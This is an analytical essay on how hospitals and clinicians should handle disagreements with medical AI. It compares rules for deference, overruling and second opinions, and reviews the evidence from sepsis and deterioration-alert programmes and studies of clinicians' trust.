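The case for deferring to AI is that a clinician who wants to be right should adopt the answer of whoever is right more often. Bjerring and Busch (2021), quoted by Pozzi and colleagues, argue that a practitioner who "honors her epistemic obligation" will align her verdict with that of a superior AI. They also think this would violate central principles of patient-centred medicine. A doctor who can't explain a recommendation has little to discuss with the patient. *Epistemic authority and medical AI* describes a similar concern that AI could bring a new form of paternalism if it replaced clinicians as the authority in medicine.

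Grote and Berens (2020) consider a case in which a dermatologist and an algorithm reach different diagnoses of a possible skin cancer with about equal confidence. They call deferring to the algorithm "a reasonable choice", since its developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts. But they say the dermatologist will struggle to decide how much weight to give the output without knowing how the algorithm produced it.

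Pozzi and colleagues object that research often exaggerates how accurate medical AI is, and that accuracy is only one consideration in choosing a treatment. PE-TER can compare the patient with many similar patients, but Dr Parker can see how the patient is doing and hear what they fear.

The lung-clot case is not a fair test of deference, because Bjerring and Busch argue for deferring to a superior AI and PE-TER is only about as good as clinicians. They also accept that a clinician's practical know-how may excuse her from following the AI if she can justify departing from it. Dr Parker could cite the earlier bleeding and what the patient told her. The remaining dispute is about who has to justify themselves, and Pozzi and colleagues object to treating a clinician's trained judgement as the lesser source from the start.

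Their account of PE-TER is also inconsistent. At one point they suppose that it compares the patient with stable, generally healthy people, although this patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding. If so, the AI used the wrong comparison group, which gives Dr Parker good reason to reject its advice, and a supporter of deference could agree with her.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images for which the correct diagnosis was known, and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. In the 395 disagreements where they accepted the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was right 95.9% of the time. In the 104 where they rejected it, their final diagnosis was right 31.7% of the time.

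By these counts, clinicians would have been right in fewer than one in ten disputes if they had always kept their first diagnosis, and in between 76% and 90% if they had always deferred to the AI. They actually chose case by case and were right in 83%. For this task, always deferring was therefore far better than always overruling, but it may or may not have been better than letting clinicians choose.

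### Overruling the AI

The main argument for letting clinicians overrule AI is that whoever answers for a decision should be able to refuse advice they can't verify. Pozzi and colleagues quote the World Health Organization, the American Medical Association and the EU's AI Act, all of which call for humans to be able to override AI. Some patients want this too. In the Dutch study of heart disease by Drogt and colleagues, patients said their trust depended on a valid model and on the professional's experience and continued oversight.

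A strict version of the rule would have clinicians keep their own answer whenever they can't check the AI's. Under this rule, an AI whose workings nobody can inspect would usually have no effect on decisions. Clinicians would accept its answer when it matched theirs and reject it when it didn't, so it would make them more confident but leave their accuracy unchanged.

Pozzi and colleagues' main criticism is that the guidelines say clinicians must be able to overrule an AI, but not when they should. A clinician who dislikes algorithms could use this freedom to reject a reliable system. As an example, they cite the 2015 crash of the Smiler, a roller coaster at the British theme park Alton Towers, in which five people were seriously injured after staff overruled a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that there are few documented cases of similar harm with medical AI.

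They also argue that overruling leaves no room for compromise, such as a short course of anticoagulant for the patient with the lung clot. This is unconvincing, because a doctor who may reject the whole recommendation can also follow part of it. The guidelines allow clinicians to overrule the AI but don't require it, so they leave the decision to Dr Parker without specifying what it should be.

Some clinicians already overrule AI by default. *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, an interview study about heart scans, found that when clinicians and the software disagreed, clinicians questioned the software's accuracy rather than their own, partly because the technology was new. They treated patients according to their own reading. Some remembered finding disease on scans that the AI had reported as normal or low risk, and one thought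 such a patient later had bypass surgery.

Experiences like these can make overruling the AI look safer than it is. A clinician who suspects disease when the AI doesn't orders more tests, which may confirm the suspicion. But when the AI suspects disease and the clinician overrules it, often nobody investigates further, so if the AI was right, the clinician may never find out.

### The rule of disagreement

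Under Kempt and Nagel's "rule of disagreement", the physician makes a diagnosis first and then compares it with the AI's. If the two match, the diagnosis stands. If they conflict, another physician must give an opinion. Kempt and Nagel liken this to breast screening in Germany, although the second reader there is a physician, not an AI.

The argument for this rule starts with disagreements between doctors. Kempt and Nagel treat two doctors who have the same evidence and similar expertise as peers, whose opinions deserve equal weight. When peers disagree, each has a reason to be less confident, and they can try to settle the matter by exchanging reasons. An AI can't take part in this exchange because it bases its output on correlations in its training data, and no argument from the doctor will change how it interprets the evidence. The doctor can't responsibly ignore the output, but she also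 can't find out why it differs from her own view. A second doctor can discuss the reasons with her and share responsibility for the diagnosis.

Kempt and Nagel compare the AI to a colleague who gives a conflicting diagnosis and then dies before anyone can discuss it. They say the first physician should not simply adopt that diagnosis, even if the colleague was usually right, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. But the diagnosis is just as likely to be right as it was before the colleague died, even though nobody can question the colleague about it. The first physician would be foolish to ignore it, and if she adopted it, she could take responsibility for it herself.

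Their description of AI is also partly out of date, because language models now give reasons and respond to arguments. But this doesn't make them peers. The tests by Lopez and colleagues showed that some models change their answers almost as easily in response to a wrong argument as to a right one.

The main objection to the rule is that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. Jongsma and Sand (2022) make this argument in *Agree to disagree*, a reply to Kempt and Nagel. A physician and an AI can reach the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. The physician can't ask the AI why it agrees or disagrees. Jongsma and Sand conclude that the rule would have to bring in another physician whether the two agree or disagree, so the AI would slow diagnosis instead of saving time.

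An AI's agreement can affect clinicians' confidence. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of treatment decisions, one clinician planned to give a patient fluids before trying drugs to raise her blood pressure. The AI predicted that she would not need the drugs, and the clinician said this made them more confident in the plan. The added confidence is reasonable if the prediction adds information, but it would reinforce a mistake if the AI were wrong in the same way as the clinician.

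In the trial of endoscopy for Barrett's oesophagus, the endoscopist's first answer matched the AI's in 724 decisions, and both were wrong in 84 of these, or 12%. They disagreed in another 310, and the endoscopist was wrong in 240 of these, or 77%. A second physician would therefore have been nearly seven times as likely to find a mistake in a disputed case as in an agreed one. If second opinions are scarce, this is a good reason to save them for disputes. But about a quarter of the endoscopists' initial errors were in agreed cases, which a second physician would not have reviewed under that rule.

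Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement does not prove a diagnosis correct. A hospital can check a sample of agreed cases to find out how often they are wrong, and need not review every one. In the middle-ear study, further thought after agreement did harm. Clinicians whose first diagnosis had matched the AI's changed 33 right answers to wrong ones, and no more than five wrong answers to right ones. They would have done better to keep their first answers, as Kempt and Nagel's rule requires.

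Pozzi and colleagues have two objections to using the rule for the lung clot. A second opinion takes time, and a lung clot needs prompt treatment. The second physician might also recommend yet another treatment, leaving Dr Parker with three options. The first objection is weak here because the patient is stable and Dr Parker's own plan is to wait and watch, so the delay from a phone call should do little harm. It would be much stronger if the patient were getting worse. On the second objection, Kempt and Nagel leave the final decision with the physician in charge, and Dr Parker could at least ask her colleague for reasons. Kempt and Nagel also wrote the rule for disagreements about diagnosis, and it was Pozzi and colleagues who extended it to treatment. Dr Parker and PE-TER agree that there is a clot but disagree about how to treat it.

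Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that their rule gives up much of the speed AI could offer, because the physician has to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The rule also can't work where there is no doctor, and they accept that in such places the need for care outweighs their concern about responsibility. In a small hospital with one doctor on duty at night, the doctor can follow the rule only by reaching someone elsewhere by phone.

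Many clinicians would look for more evidence when an AI disagrees with them, a step that none of the three rules includes. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* surveyed cardiologists on what they would do if an AI contradicted their judgement about coronary artery disease. The most common answer was to order further investigations. Asking a colleague was also common, and a few would take no further action.

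### Sorting disagreements by kind

Pozzi and colleagues argue that clinicians should work out what a disagreement is about before deciding how to handle it. It may concern the evidence, how much weight the evidence deserves, or which outcomes matter most. They think each kind needs a different response, and that some disagreements don't need resolving.

If Dr Parker finds that PE-TER had no record of the earlier bleeding, the disagreement is about evidence, and she can add the information and run the AI again. Supporters of all three rules could accept this, because none of them has a reason to defend advice based on an incomplete record. Starke, Drogt and Jongsma suggest in *Computer Says* that AI systems should show when a recommendation also requires something only the patient can provide. For example, PE-TER's screen could state that its advice doesn't account for the patient's experience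 of anticoagulants.

If PE-TER did have the record, the disagreement may be about how much the earlier bleeding should count, which a test result is unlikely to settle. Dr Parker could reconsider her view and give a short course of anticoagulant, which Pozzi and colleagues present as a sensible middle way. It may be sensible, but it is not automatically safer than either original option, because it could expose the patient to some risk of bleeding while giving less protection against the clot.

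Dr Parker and PE-TER could also agree on every fact and still recommend different treatments. Suppose, with invented figures, that the full dose would prevent two serious clots for every 100 patients like this one and cause three serious bleeds. The full dose is then better if a clot is more than 1.5 times as bad as a bleed, and monitoring is better if it isn't. Both recommendations are cautious, one about clots and the other about bleeding. A more accurate AI would not settle the disagreement, and neither would a second physician, who might weigh the two harms differently.

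The patient has the best claim to decide that question. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* objects that patients can't reasonably judge between a clinician and an AI when they lack the knowledge to assess either. That is a good reason not to ask a patient whether a scan shows a clot. But Dr Parker would be asking whether the patient is more afraid of a clot or a bleed, which the patient can answer once the risks are clearly explained, without having to judge the AI.

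In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma give another example, where asking for preferences would not be enough. A doctor thinks a 68-year-old's symptoms come from the gut and recommends an outpatient appointment, while the AI reports a high probability of a heart problem and recommends admission. Heart tests can help resolve this factual disagreement. If the doctor is wrong, waiting could be fatal, whereas an unnecessary test usually does much less harm, so she should probably order the tests even if she still thinks the AI is wrong.

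The clinician who does this sorting is a party to the dispute, so an overconfident doctor could dismiss a correct warning by deciding that the AI had merely weighed the evidence differently. Sorting also takes time, and it gives staff no clear instruction when they can't tell what kind of disagreement they have. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that a standard protocol for all disagreements would be unwise, but a junior doctor on a night shift still needs to know what to do. The hospital could ask staff to look for missing evidence and consult the patient about preferences first, then apply a fixed rule to the disputes that remain.

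### Choosing a rule by accuracy and overlap

A hospital could choose that fixed rule separately for each type of case, based on how accurate the clinicians and the AI are relative to each other and how much their errors overlap. These two measurements sort cases into four zones.

| Zone | Type of case | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Human-dominant | Clinicians are clearly more accurate | The clinician decides, and the AI at most prompts a second look |
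| AI-dominant | The AI is clearly more accurate | The AI's answer stands unless the clinician has information it lacked |
| Disagreement resolution | Similar accuracy, different errors | A second physician settles disputes |
| Hybrid review | Similar accuracy, similar errors | Clinicians review the AI's output with the case, including some cases where it agrees with them |

The last two zones differ because errors that overlap don't cause disputes, so a rule that applies only to disputes will never catch them.

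For a yes-or-no diagnosis, all three rules give the same answer when the clinician and the AI agree. The table shows how the rules differ overall if the clinician is right in 80% of cases, the AI in 90%, and a second physician in 80% of disputes.

| | Errors independent | Errors correlated (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in dispute | 26% | 14% |
| AI right in a dispute | 69% | 86% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 8% |
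| Accuracy if the clinician always overrules | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy if the clinician always defers | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy if a second physician settles disputes | 93% | 89% |

Relying on the second physician is better than deferring to the AI only if the physician is right more often than the AI in disputes. In the Barrett's oesophagus trial, the physician would have had to be right in more than 77% of disputes. The hospital therefore needs to know how accurate everyone is in disputed cases, which may be much harder than the rest.

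Overall accuracy can even put a case in the wrong zone. The sepsis tool in the earlier worked example gives the right answer for 896 of 1,000 patients. A doctor who never suspected sepsis would be right about 960 of them but miss every patient who had it. These cases would be human-dominant if judged by overall accuracy. But if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the tool's errors do as much harm as 168 false alarms, and the doctor's do as much as 360. The hospital has to count misses and false alarms separately and decide how bad each is.

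Published comparisons may not provide the figures needed to settle disagreements. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the trial of GPT-4 as a first or second opinion, the AI alone scored higher than doctors without it. That might suggest an AI-dominant zone, but the scores are averages on written cases, with no patient to examine, and they don't show who was right when the two disagreed. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* recommends comparing a clinician using AI with human reasoning alone. That comparison is useful for deciding whether to buy a tool, but it can't show whether the AI would do better still without the clinician.

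A hospital that wants its own figures would have to record the clinician's answer before the AI's appeared, and later establish which was correct. It would also need many cases. If it checked 1,000 cases and 14% were disputes, it would have 140 disputes. If the AI were right in 86% of them, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. A type of patient who made up a tenth of those disputes would account for only 14. If the AI were right in 12 of them, its true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 96%.

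Treatment decisions like Dr Parker's are even harder to place in a zone. If the patient takes the anticoagulant and bleeds, nobody learns what would have happened without it. Trials could show which treatment is better on average for similar patients, but not whether Dr Parker or PE-TER was right about this one. The right choice also depends on what the patient prefers.

The zones also change as the AI improves. *The Model Mastery Lifecycle* (2024) describes how the division of tasks between people and AI should change as an AI gets better at them, and identifies a "zone of uncertainty" in which the choice is hardest. In the example with independent errors, the second physician stops being useful once the AI's accuracy passes about 94%, because the AI is then right in more than 80% of disputes and deferring to it is more accurate than relying on the physician. A hospital that kept the rule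 of disagreement after that point would use more of its doctors' time and get slightly less accurate diagnoses.

An update can also make an AI worse for some patients, or change which errors it shares with clinicians, so the hospital has to repeat its measurements. This is harder once a type of case is AI-dominant, because clinicians who defer to the AI have no reason to form their own answers. The hospital then stops collecting the disagreements it would need to notice that the AI had got worse. It would have to keep asking clinicians to answer some cases without the AI, even after it stopped relying on their answers.

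## Sepsis and deterioration alerts in hospital use

A hospital that runs sepsis or deterioration alerts has to decide who responds and who may call off the response, even if it never writes a rule for disagreements. Some hospitals alert the staff treating the patient. Others alert a nurse elsewhere in the building, or the rapid response team, critical care staff who come to patients getting worse on ordinary wards. The table compares six programmes, two of which use the Epic Deterioration Index. This index scores a patient's risk of getting worse from 0 to 100 and is separate from Epic's sepsis model.

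| Programme | Who gets the alert | What they must do | Who can stop it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model | Whoever the hospital chooses | Usually respond to a pop-up | Usually the person who gets it | The hospital's own protocol |
| Sepsis Watch (Duke) | A rapid response nurse | Review the record and phone the treating doctor | The doctor, during the call | The nurse tracks treatment |
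| TREWS (Johns Hopkins) | The treating clinicians | Confirm or dismiss it | A treating clinician | Treatment orders, if confirmed |
| Deterioration Index (Stanford) | The patient's nurse and physician | Hold a huddle with a checklist | The two of them | Whatever they agree on |
| Deterioration Index (RWJBarnabas) | The rapid response team | Assess the patient | Preset rules, then the team | Critical care at the bedside, if needed |
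| Risk display (University of Virginia) | Anyone who looks at the screen | Nothing | Nobody needs to | Whatever staff choose |

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of American hospitals had the Epic Sepsis Model before outside researchers published a large test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with diagnoses in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. With a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of the stays it flagged were false alarms. Its area under the curve was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

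The model also seldom found patients whom doctors had overlooked. Of the 2,552 patients, it flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. Another Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), suggests why. The model's area under the curve was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and 0.53 with only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A doctor who orders that test already suspects an infection, so much of the model's apparent accuracy came from data doctors created by acting on that suspicion.

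Changing who received the alerts could not have fixed this. Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

### Sepsis Watch and TREWS

Duke University Hospital introduced Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in 2018. Sendak and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. A rapid response nurse watches a list of patients sorted by risk, reviews the records of those at high risk, and phones the doctor treating them. If the doctor agrees that the patient may have sepsis, the nurse tracks whether treatment is on time. The nurse filters the alerts, so the doctor hears from a colleague who has reviewed the case and can answer questions about it.

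This arrangement depends on the nurse's standing with the doctors. Elish and Watkins (2020) found in *Repairing Innovation* that nurses had to work out when to phone a busy doctor and how to present a warning without seeming to question the doctor's competence. The Sendak paper describes building the programme and does not measure its effect on patients. According to DIHI, Duke's innovation institute, the hospital's newer deterioration system sends an automated page when a patient's risk crosses a threshold, then silences alerts about that patient for six hours.

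In TREWS, developed at Johns Hopkins, a treating clinician evaluates an alert by opening a page that shows the findings behind it, then confirming or dismissing it. According to Henry and colleagues (2022), physicians and other clinicians who write orders evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those. This response rate is high for a procedure that leaves clinicians free to disagree.

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, all of whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how sick the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

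All of these patients had an alert, so the comparison can't show whether hospitals do better with TREWS than without it. At most, it shows the effect of prompt confirmation, and even that is uncertain. Clinicians may confirm alerts faster when the ward is quiet or the symptoms are typical, and such patients might do better anyway. In 2025, Cleveland Clinic, which uses a commercial version of the system, announced that a pilot had produced a tenth as many false alerts and identified 46% more cases of sepsis. Those figures don't show whether fewer patients died.

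A Korean study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, has a similar weakness. Of 2,906 ward patients with an alert, staff reassessed or treated 1,409 within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of these patients and 2.07% of the others. But a patient whose heart stopped two hours after the alert, before anyone had responded, would be counted among the others. Some of the difference may arise because patients had to avoid cardiac arrest until staff responded to be counted in the first group.

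### Alerting the rapid response team automatically

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, moved the decision to call for help away from the bedside. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* describes how a committee began testing the Epic Deterioration Index in 2023 and adjusted the alerts because there were too many. The committee then decided to send them to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the doctor in charge, to reduce paperwork and avoid delays. When a patient's score is 60 or more, the team receives a text message with the main reason for the alert.

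The software withholds these messages for patients who already receive intensive care, patients receiving comfort care, and patients who had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

Nahass and colleagues (2026, *NEJM AI*) compared high-risk patients at 11 of the system's hospitals before and after the change.

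| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 10,803 | 12,329 |
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Stays with a team activation | 25.3% | 37.5% |

After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of dying were 18% lower (odds ratio 0.82). There was no clear change among patients with scores just below the threshold. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly, according to RWJBarnabas Health (2026). Pennic takes this as proof that earlier visits prevent unnecessary transfers, but the result would be the same if many of the extra visits were to patients who did not need intensive care.

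### What the before-and-after comparison leaves open

The raw death rates give an odds ratio of about 0.76, compared with 0.82 after adjustment, so the adjustment removed roughly a quarter of the apparent benefit. The adjusted ratio corresponds to a fall in the death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%, which is 3.3 percentage points instead of 4.5. Differences that the researchers could not measure might account for more of the apparent benefit.

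The rollout may also have changed which patients counted as high-risk. The score uses vital signs and nursing assessments, and nurses who know about it may record these more often, giving a patient more chances to cross the threshold briefly. If the 1,526 additional patients in the second period were such cases and only 5% of them died, the death rate would have dropped from 23.1% to 20.9% without any improvement in care. The additional patients could equally have come from a longer second period or busier hospitals. The hospital system was also finishing its move to Epic's records during the rollout, which could have affected what staff recorded.

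Other treatments may have improved over the same years. The result for patients just below the threshold is some evidence against this explanation, because a general improvement should have benefited them too. But they were less sick, with fewer deaths to prevent, so an improvement among them would have been harder to detect. The study also counted deaths in hospital. If the team's visits led more dying patients to choose hospice care elsewhere, the hospital death rate would fall without anyone living longer.

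The size of the effect is another reason for caution. For every 100 stays, there were about 12 more activations and, after adjustment, about 3.3 fewer deaths. If the extra activations alone prevented those deaths, more than one in four of these activations saved a life, which seems too high. The team may also have reached some patients sooner than it otherwise would have, a benefit that the activation rate doesn't capture. RWJBarnabas Health reports that the researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notification. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author, credits "the partnership around the algorithm".

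### Who can still say no

Before the change, a nurse or doctor who thought a patient with a high score looked well could decide not to call the team. Now the team gets the message even if bedside staff think the call is unnecessary, although the system's guidelines say that AI must not replace physicians' own assessments. Bedside staff can presumably still argue against a treatment once the team arrives.

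Losing that veto may help a nurse who is worried but reluctant to go over a doctor's head. An automatic message brings in critical care staff without relying on the nurse to challenge a colleague, or on a doctor happening to overhear, as in Adam Hart's case. The nurse also doesn't have to justify the call.

The team now has most of the authority to override the alert. Even after the change, 62.5% of high-risk stays had no activation. The published figures don't show how many of these stays were due to the suppression rules and how often the team read the message and decided not to come. If team members decide from the record alone, they may dismiss a true alert because they can't see the patient, or spend time on one that the bedside nurse could have quickly explained. Calling the nurse first would give them information that the score lacks.

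The suppression rules are overrides that the hospital wrote in advance, and they work only if the record is up to date. A dying patient whose family has agreed to comfort care could still get an urgent visit if nobody has entered the order, and a bedside nurse would need a quick way to stop it. Automatic calls could make ward staff less watchful if they assume the team will always hear about a patient in trouble. Staff still need to call the team when a patient in trouble has a low score.

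Stanford used the same index but left the first decision to the bedside team. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes how the system alerted a patient's nurse and physician together when the score reached 65 and told them to hold the huddle. The researchers compared patients whose scores were just above and just below the threshold, which makes the groups more alike than groups from different years. The alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in a combined measure of team activations, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests.

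Stanford counted a call to the rapid response team as a bad outcome, because a huddle that solves the problem early makes the call unnecessary. But a huddle that wrongly reassures everyone also reduces calls, at least until the patient gets worse. In New Jersey, more calls were a sign that the programme was working. A hospital choosing between the two procedures would therefore have to compare deaths rather than calls.

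### A trial of displayed risk

In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) tested a display at the University of Virginia that showed staff a patient's risk but did not require anyone to respond. The trial covered 10,422 visits to an 85-bed ward for heart patients. The software used continuous signals from bedside monitors to estimate the risk of an imminent emergency, and the display showed how that risk was changing. The researchers randomly assigned groups of patients to have the display on or off, and trained the staff to use it.

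The display did not improve outcomes. The main measure was hours free of serious events (death, cardiac arrest, emergency surgery, an emergency breathing tube or an emergency transfer to intensive care) in the 21 days after admission. Among patients who had such an event, those with the display had more event-free hours, but the difference was not statistically significant. The scores carried some information, since patients with a large spike in risk stayed in hospital twice as long on average (6.8 days against 3.4).

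Staff moved 11% of patients into or out of beds with the display, which removed those patients from the analysis. They tended to move sicker patients towards the displays, and Keim-Malpass and colleagues acknowledge that this undermined the randomisation. This pattern also suggests that clinicians thought the display was useful, so the trial lost some of the patients for whom they most wanted it. The result is therefore weaker evidence against displays than a trial of this size would normally provide.

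A display may fail to change care because somebody has to notice the rising curve, decide that it is their job to respond, and find something to treat. If each of these happens half the time, only one rise in eight leads to treatment. Without a threshold, a curve also has no obvious point at which a nurse should call a doctor. Clinicians at Vanderbilt seldom acted on the suicide-risk icon, another passive display.

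A score can also be accurate without giving clinicians anything new to act on. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes a test of a risk score in emergency care. The score had an area under the curve of 0.84, at least as good as clinicians' intuition, but it changed the treatment plan for only 1 of 644 patients.

But one large randomised trial suggests that hospitals do not always need to make a response compulsory. CONCERN, an early warning system, shows a colour-coded risk level in the patient's record and lets staff decide how to respond. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, and that 0.55% of patients died in units with the system, compared with 0.95% in units without it. CONCERN predicts risk from how nurses document their care, because nurses tend to check a patient more often and write more notes when they are worried. The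 display may have worked because it alerted doctors to worries they would not otherwise have known about. The Virginia display, by contrast, used monitor readings that staff on a heart ward already watch closely. The trials did not test this explanation.

### Separating the procedure from the model

The rise in team activations in New Jersey is the effect most safely credited to the procedure. The hospitals started sending messages to the team, and the team saw more of the patients those messages were about. The fall in deaths is harder to attribute because the same rollout introduced the scores, the training and the automatic messages together.

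Older programmes suggest that automatic notification can help without AI. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two British ward areas where software sent abnormal vital signs straight to the rapid response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%), a relative fall of about a fifth, much like the raw fall in New Jersey. Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022), in *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)*, found that resuscitations dropped from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 inpatient days after a Saudi hospital began relaying vital signs and warning scores automatically. Both studies compared patients before and after the change, so they share the New Jersey study's weaknesses.

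The Epic Deterioration Index is not exceptionally accurate either. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores at seven Yale hospitals. The index had an area under the curve of 0.808, compared with 0.829 for NEWS, which nurses can add up by hand from vital signs, and 0.895 for the best AI score. Sending NEWS scores automatically to the same team might therefore have achieved much of what the index did in New Jersey.

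The model's accuracy still limits what any procedure can achieve. At Stanford's threshold, only about 20% of the index's alerts were correct. It also caught only about 20% of the patients who went on to deteriorate, so even a perfect huddle after every alert would have reached only about one in five of them. A better model could find more of these patients or raise fewer false alarms, but staff would still have to respond to its alerts for patients to benefit.

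Mount Sinai Hospital in New York tested whether sending a model's alerts to staff helped patients, in a non-randomised study of 2,740 people. *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports that the software generated alerts for every patient, but staff received them for only one of the two groups. Patients in that group were 43% more likely to have their care stepped up and significantly less likely to die. Since the same model scored both groups, any benefit depended on staff seeing the alerts. The study doesn't show whether delivering the alerts another way would have worked better.

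Larger studies are also testing models and procedures together. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* followed 164,761 admissions at three Korean hospitals that introduced an AI system at different times, and found that the system was associated with a 15% lower death rate. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, have published the plan for a trial in which hospital units start using such a system in random order. The trial should give firmer evidence on whether the combination works.

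A hospital system could separate the effect of the AI model from the effect of bypassing the nurse by randomly assigning its wards to three groups. In the first group, the Epic index would alert the bedside nurse, who would decide whether to call the rapid response team. In the second, it would alert the team directly. In the third, NEWS would alert the team directly, with its threshold set to produce the same number of alerts. Comparing deaths between the first two groups would show the effect of taking the decision away from the nurse, and comparing the last two would show what the AI model adds over NEWS.

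## How experience and override records change trust

Over years of using an alert, staff learn how some of its warnings turn out. Their trust should follow what they learn, but it can also change for reasons unrelated to the alert's accuracy, such as a long shift or a run of bad luck. An override log, which records when staff overrode an alert and what happened next, can correct misplaced trust or distrust if staff fill it in honestly.

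### What a hit, a false alarm and a miss are worth

The doctor from earlier gave a new sepsis tool an even chance of being good or useless. Once she knows whether a patient had sepsis, she can use the case to revise that estimate. The table shows how confident she should then be that the tool is good, and how confident a colleague should be who started out 95% sure it was.

| What happened | Started at 50% | Started at 95% |
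|---|---|---|
| Alert, patient had sepsis | 86% | 99% |
| Alert, patient did not have sepsis | 44% | 94% |
| No alert, patient had sepsis | 19% | 81% |

A false alarm should barely reduce trust, because even the good tool sends three false alarms for every correct alert. After one correct alert and three false alarms, the doctor should be about 75% sure that the tool is good. If she notices only that three of the four alerts were wrong, she will conclude that it is probably bad.

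A miss is much more damaging. A doctor who barely knows the tool is right to lose most of her trust after one, while a colleague with a long record to go on should lose much less. A hit on a patient nobody suspected of having an infection also shows that the tool can add to the doctor's own judgement, unlike a hit on a patient already receiving antibiotics.

Clinicians can learn from past cases only if they find out whether the AI was right. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, a study of AI that reads chest X-rays, doctors grew more confident when the AI's output matched their own reading or the radiologist's report. The radiologist's report is the better test because it can show doctors that the AI was right when they were wrong.

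One clinician's experience is also a small sample. If a quarter of a tool's alerts are correct, about one nurse in 18 will find that her first ten are all false. A hospital that checks 400 of the tool's alerts on its own patients will know the share of correct ones to within about four percentage points. Clinicians in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* wanted both this kind of local evidence and their institution's endorsement.

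A brief trial can make doctors more open to using AI before they have used it enough to learn how often it is wrong. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the share of doctors open to using AI for complex reasoning rose from 91% to 99% after a single session.

### Trust after visible errors

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) tracked trust from case to case. They recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel and did not verify their credentials. Each participant read 21 invented cases with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. The AI's advice was correct in 10 cases and deliberately wrong in 11. Participants accepted or rejected the advice and rated it from 1 to 7 for trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it, then learned whether it was right.

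The average rating fell by about 0.03 points per case, or roughly half a point over the series. The drop was small for an AI that was wrong more than half the time, and it appeared in only one of the two sets of cases. Participants rated wrong advice about 0.8 points lower than correct advice, yet they accepted half of the wrong advice (374 of 748 recommendations). They rejected 16% of the correct advice, although the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Ward staff rarely get such prompt feedback on every decision.

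In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) report "trust collapse", in which trust fell significantly after errors even though the AI was performing within expected bounds. They cite two studies for this, one a simulation of intensive care.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey and colleagues, 2025), 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones interpreted X-rays with an AI. On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified staff. The drop of 0.7 points is too small to call a collapse, and the researchers did not test whether it was statistically significant. Sixteen of the 94 participants gave no final rating, so the averages before and after cover different sets of people. The AI was also wrong in roughly a third of the decisions, once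 with 99.3% confidence, so the participants had good reason to trust it less.

Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust, and 10 of these reported that it was miscalibrated. Most of the other 47 could easily have missed miscalibration, because only six of the 57 used a measure that compared trust with whether the AI was right. Forty-one asked people how much they trusted the AI. The review also lists 11 studies as finding well-calibrated trust, nearly twice as many as used a measure that could show it.

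### False alarms and long shifts

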